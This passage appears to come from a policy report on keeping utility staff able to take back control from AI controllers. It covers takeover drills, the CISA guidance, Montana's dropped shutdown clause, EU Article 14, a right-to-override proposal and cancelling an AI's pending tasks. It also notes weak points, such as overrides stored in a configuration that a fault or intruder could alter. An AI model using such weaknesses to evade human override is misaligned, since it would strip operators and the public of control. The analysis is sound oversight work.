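A utility could also make a successful takeover a condition of deployment. Before the AI received any authority, an ordinary shift would have to take over from it without notice, stabilise the plant within a time limit and keep the supply going for a set period. The utility could use the nuclear trials to set the time limit and a margin for error, but the trials are only indirect evidence that such a condition would keep people ready to replace a learned controller.

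A single test before deployment of whether staff can take over would be too easy to pass, because they would have been running the plant themselves until then. Later, their skills would fade and some of them would retire. The first result is more useful as a baseline for later tests. If crews took 12 minutes to take over in the first year and 25 in the fourth, the utility could restrict the AI's authority until they improved.

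Companies are more likely to track the AI's performance than their own staff's. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants said that humans are currently involved in each decision by default, and many expected a move towards supervision only. One person from the energy industry proposed to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Under such a plan, people would get less practice as the AI's record improved, so each step should also depend on a test of whether they can still take over.

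### When a drill or an override does harm

Drills require overtime and simulator time and reduce the AI's savings, which is hardest on small utilities. They can also be dangerous if staff switch off protective equipment to run them. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* recounts that in April 1986 the crew at Chernobyl disabled two automatic shutdown circuits to keep them from interfering with a planned turbine test. The crew was not practising manual control, but any exercise on a working plant can carry the same danger. During a takeover drill, staff should leave the protective equipment active and follow stopping conditions set in advance.

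Chernobyl is also an extreme case of people overriding automation they should have left alone, but there are more ordinary ones. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. In the air traffic experiment, the students with less automation intervened more often between aircraft that were not going to conflict. Bainbridge also quotes a 1972 observation that people overrode a computer much more often when their workload was heavy, which may be when they most needed its help.

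An unnecessary override at a waterworks may only waste electricity, but on a strained grid it could cause the overload that the controller was preventing. Drills that always end in a takeover could encourage unnecessary overrides. In some drills, the controller should behave unusually but correctly, so that operators also practise checking an independent gauge and leaving the controller in charge.

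## Laws and guidance on returning from AI to human control

A utility that uses a learned controller to run pumps or breakers faces few binding rules on how its staff must be able to take over. American, Australian and allied agencies recommend a way back to conventional or manual control. The European Union will require one for some systems from December 2027. Montana's legislature considered requiring one in 2025 but then dropped the idea. None of these measures requires controls that are independent of the AI, although nuclear regulators require controls that are independent of protection computers.

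### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice comes from CISA and its eight partner agencies, which want every process that uses AI to have a way to switch back from it. They advise utilities to set thresholds in advance for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. Utilities should also update their existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the AI's possible failures and the ways to bypass or replace it.

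A threshold set in advance spares the operator a difficult judgement. For example, a waterworks might decide to switch from its dosing AI to manual control whenever two consecutive hand samples miss the chlorine target by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre. An operator who gets the second bad result at 3 a.m. then doesn't have to phone a colleague for permission, unlike operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, who did.

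CISA and its partners tell utilities to agree with suppliers, before buying a product, on when its AI features can be disabled, and to keep control over disabling them. Utilities should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in, and staff can't bypass a feature they don't know about, so the agencies recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them.

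The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly out of concern that AI may respond too slowly for some processes. They don't list the functions that AI should never control alone. Where AI rewrites the control logic, they suggest using a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to trigger mandatory human intervention.

They warn against using language models for safety decisions because a model may produce a plausible but false answer. CISA also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. A successful test is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a PLC. The warning covers only safety decisions, so its literal terms don't apply to a language model that schedules pumps to save electricity, even though a bad schedule could make the water unsafe.

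The agencies do not ask for a physically separate override path. Their closest advice is to prefer designs in which the control network pushes measurements out to the AI and gives it no standing access in return. This suits AI that only reads data and gives advice, such as the maintenance forecaster in their worked example, but an AI that sends setpoints needs access to the control network. The advice is also meant to stop attackers from using the AI's connection, and a utility could follow all of it while its operators still depended on the same servers and screens as the AI.

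The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements, and they acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing. A utility could use the guidance's headings to draft an override duty for a contract, but it would have to set the numerical requirements itself.

### How Montana dropped its shutdown clause

Montana nearly enacted such a duty. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) mainly to create a "right to compute", a limit on the government's power to restrict private computing. One section would have required anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".

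The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a risk management policy. Legislators rewrote its section on returning from AI to human control before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" |
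| Return to human control | Ability to disable the AI's control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Operation without the AI | A fallback, with a redundancy and mitigation plan | No duty |
| Harm from a shutdown | Consider possible disruption | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Put into effect, review every year and test | Develop after deploying the AI |

The introduced bill would have required a water company to have a working way to run its plant without the AI, but the law lets the company put the AI in charge first and write the policy later, with no deadline, test or penalty. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The law also names "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

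A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the law doesn't require the plan to mention AI. A pipeline company could perhaps rely on its federal plan for manual operation. That plan would be more useful in an emergency than a general policy on AI risk.

The law's definition of covered AI leaves further gaps. It doesn't explain what makes a decision consequential, and it excludes systems meant for a "narrow procedural task". The supplier of a chlorine-dosing model might argue that dosing is such a task. The law also excludes most software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, so an assistant that advises operators would probably be exempt.

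No clear reason for removing the shutdown clause is on record. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an article from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the removal without explaining it. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering", and complained of unfairness to business. Those remarks are weak evidence of why the clause was removed, because they concerned AI regulation in general and Zolnikov's own bill had contained the clause.

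The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) contains only a duty to write a policy and does not require an off switch. Someone who read only an early account of the bill, or only the last page of the enacted text, could conclude otherwise. The introduced bill's title included the words "shutdown capabilities", and that last page prints them directly before the words that replaced them, probably because the strikethrough was lost.

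The rest of the law could make it harder to bring the clause back. State and local restrictions on private computing must now be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which MultiState describes as a very difficult standard to satisfy. The introduced bill listed the return of infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the enacted law lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend an override rule in court, but a power company challenging it would have a stronger case than under the original text.

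As of April 2025, MultiState had reported no other state taking up the shutdown idea. It named two related measures: an Arizona law that stopped local governments from restricting computing in people's homes, and a constitutional amendment on the right to compute that New Hampshire was considering. Both were about protecting computer users from the government, and MultiState did not mention a duty in either to return infrastructure to human control.

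### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will go further than Montana's law for the systems it covers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The staff in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

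The supplier can build these measures into the product or specify them for the utility to carry out. Neither kind has to be separate from the AI, so a stop button on the AI's own screen could qualify, although it might freeze along with the software. The article is also about halting the AI system safely, which isn't the same as keeping the plant running. If a learned controller at a waterworks stops and leaves every pump at its last setting, the water tower may still overflow.

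Whether Article 14 applies depends on the AI's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, the relevant entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Being used at a utility isn't enough for an AI to qualify under this entry. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the entry "a narrow gateway" under the Commission's draft guidelines, because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

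The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition and the dates. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for the non-safety side of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

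A chlorine-dosing controller would probably be a safety component, because a large error could poison people or leave germs in the water. A pump scheduler is harder to classify. Its supplier could call it an energy optimiser, but an engineer might object that a bad schedule can empty the mains. The supplier determines the intended purpose and so has some influence over whether the duties apply.

The European Union postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI in service before the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that installs one unit before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

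This could exempt a learned controller for many years. It is also unclear whether retraining, which the data-centre cooling AI described earlier underwent every day, would count as a significant change of design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That deadline may apply to many municipal waterworks, but not to privately owned power companies.

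### A right to override

In both Montana's bill and the EU Act, the person who takes over works for the operator. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving that power to outsiders as well. The proposal has three levels and covers electricity demand response, heating and ventilation in buildings, and traffic signals.

| Level | Who can act | When | Longest duration |
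|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2 | Designated city official | Poor service, unequal harm or lack of access beyond a set limit | 72 hours |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Any resident can file a request, but only the official or the board can order the longer pauses. Four measurements trigger an override. One is a predicted hazard rate, with a suggested limit of one in 10,000 per hour, equal to about one hazardous event every 14 months. Another is 30 minutes in a day without accessible service for a protected group. The third is a service-quality score that each city defines. The fourth is a disparity ratio, which for a power shortage is:

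disparity = (unserved energy ÷ demand, for the protected group) ÷ (unserved energy ÷ demand, for everyone else)

Under the suggested limit of 1.2, customers with medical or accessibility needs may lose at most 12% of the electricity they need when other customers lose 10% of theirs. Mushkani gives a simple proof that a fallback which respects this limit at every step also respects it over any longer period, so a city can check the rule step by step without forecasting the whole outage.

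When a measurement crosses its limit, a fallback that engineers have already tested replaces the AI. For electricity, the fallback rotates power cuts among customers, protects clinics and lifts, and makes dispatch decisions without machine learning.

Mushkani simulated a day with a shortage of electricity. The original controller minimised a cost that put protected customers at a disadvantage.

| | Original controller | With override |
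|---|---|---|
| Total unserved energy | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Protected customers' share | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Other customers' share | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

Mushkani held the total shortage constant, so the override didn't save any electricity. It moved about 35.5 megawatt-hours of cuts from protected customers to others, whose losses more than doubled. This is a choice about fairness, even though many people would accept it to keep medical equipment running. For that reason, Mushkani wants cities to set the limits through public discussion.

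In a second simulation, staff at a community centre overrode a heating schedule that lowered the temperature at 8 p.m., although older people stayed until 10. The override removed two hours of discomfort and increased energy use by 77 kilowatt-hours, or about 1%. In a third simulation, the typical pedestrian near places such as centres for older people waited 56 seconds to cross instead of 90, while the average vehicle was delayed six seconds longer.

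All the data were synthetic, and no operator had to take over from a failing AI. In the electricity simulation, software detected the disparity and applied the fallback. The results therefore show that a well-designed fallback can distribute harm differently, but they don't show that people could regain control in time. The limits, roles and fallbacks are stored in the same versioned configuration as the software that runs the AI. This makes them easy to audit, but a fault or intruder that altered the configuration could disable the override too.

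The four-hour limit on an engineer's stop is another weakness. It protects the public if an engineer switches off a useful system and forgets about it. But finding out why a learned controller misbehaved may take weeks, and the conditions for a city official's pause don't mention safety. A utility adopting this scheme should let a safety stop continue until somebody has shown that the AI is fit to resume control.

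### Stopping the tasks already in the queue

Switching off an AI may not stop everything it has started. In November 2026, Gleb Tsipursky argued in a guest column for Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, that a stop command has to cover pending tasks. Charlotte Water, an American utility that had involved its employees in drawing up an AI framework, prompted the column. Tsipursky wanted the next test of that framework to be operational.

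For example, suppose an AI sends the SCADA system 24 hourly pump settings at midnight, starting with the setting for that hour. An operator loses confidence in the AI and switches it off at 9.30 a.m. Ten settings have already taken effect, but the SCADA system will still carry out the other 14 as ordinary commands. When a pump starts at 2 p.m., the operator may think that the AI is still running or that a colleague started the pump.

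Returning to human control is harder when an AI agent works through several programs. Besides changing pump settings, the agent might have ordered maintenance from a contractor and chemicals from a supplier, and passed part of the work to another agent. Stopping the first agent would leave the rest in progress. A utility therefore needs a list of pending tasks that the AI cannot edit, with the AI's name on each task it started. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would help.

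Cancelling everything at once can also be dangerous. If the AI has closed one valve and is about to open another, cancelling the second step could leave a district without water. Staff need to decide beforehand which kinds of task to cancel, which to finish and which to reverse. The problem is smaller for controllers like those at the Trane sites, which chose new settings every five minutes and had no day-long schedule to cancel.

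### How the rules and proposals compare

| Text | Separation | Priority | Reach | Time | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Limits the AI's access, but asks for no separate path | Return to conventional or manual control | Plans to bypass or replace the AI | Thresholds for switching, but no time limit | Keep manual skills; no schedule of drills |
| Montana, introduced | Not required | People can disable the AI's control | Operation must continue without the AI | "Reasonable" | Test the policy |
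| Montana, enacted | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU Article 14 | Not required | Staff can override or reverse outputs | The AI must halt safely; running the plant not covered | No limit | Staff must be able to understand and monitor the AI; no drills |
| Right-to-Override | Not required | The fallback replaces the AI for a fixed period | Fallbacks tested in advance | Limits how long an override lasts, not how soon it works | Drills for operators and civic observers |
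| Stop command | Not the subject | Covers commands already sent | Depends on the systems holding the tasks | Pending tasks may act hours later | Calls for an operational test |

Time may be a more important gap than separation, which is the most obvious one. None of these texts requires a utility to work out how long its staff have before harm occurs and then show that they can act sooner, which is the core of the nuclear method. Montana's "reasonable amount of time" could have led to such a calculation if a regulator had interpreted it strictly, since what is reasonable for a reservoir would be much too slow for chlorine dosing.

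Montana's bill, as introduced, had the broadest reach because it required the utility to keep operating without the AI. Many designs could meet that requirement, but a stop button alone would not be enough.

### Should the law prescribe a separate channel?

A law that requires only that a person can stop the AI allows the cheapest design. A supplier will probably add a button to the existing screen, and the utility may not discover what the button depends on until the screen freezes. An inspector can check more easily whether a switch has its own wiring than whether oversight is "effective". A small utility also has little power to demand special equipment from a large supplier, but a legal requirement would put that equipment in every product.

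A utility saves money from the AI every day, while its customers suffer much of the harm if an override fails. Separate wiring is cheaper to include when a panel is built than to add later, so a utility that waits until after an accident to install it may pay much more.

Operators can argue that their processes differ too much for a single design, since a fuel pipeline can often stop safely but a waterworks usually can't. A detailed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose, as the Polish serial requirement did when attackers bypassed the serial link through the router. The North American rules on serial links gave utilities a reason to leave relays hard to reach and didn't make them easier to override.

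Cost is a serious objection to separate panels for companies with many unstaffed sites. If a panel costs $20,000, a water company with 300 sites would spend $6 million, which would also pay for six more operators at $100,000 a year for ten years. If the company has too few people to visit the sites, hiring operators may be the better use of the money.

These objections count against requiring a particular cable or panel, but not against requiring a result. A regulator could extend the nuclear method to utilities by requiring each one to switch off the AI, along with any equipment it shares with the operators, and pass a timed drill on its critical functions. Each utility would choose its own design. A waterworks whose staff could still run the pumps from their usual screens during the drill would need no new panel, but one whose screens went blank would have to install separate controls or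 give the AI less authority.
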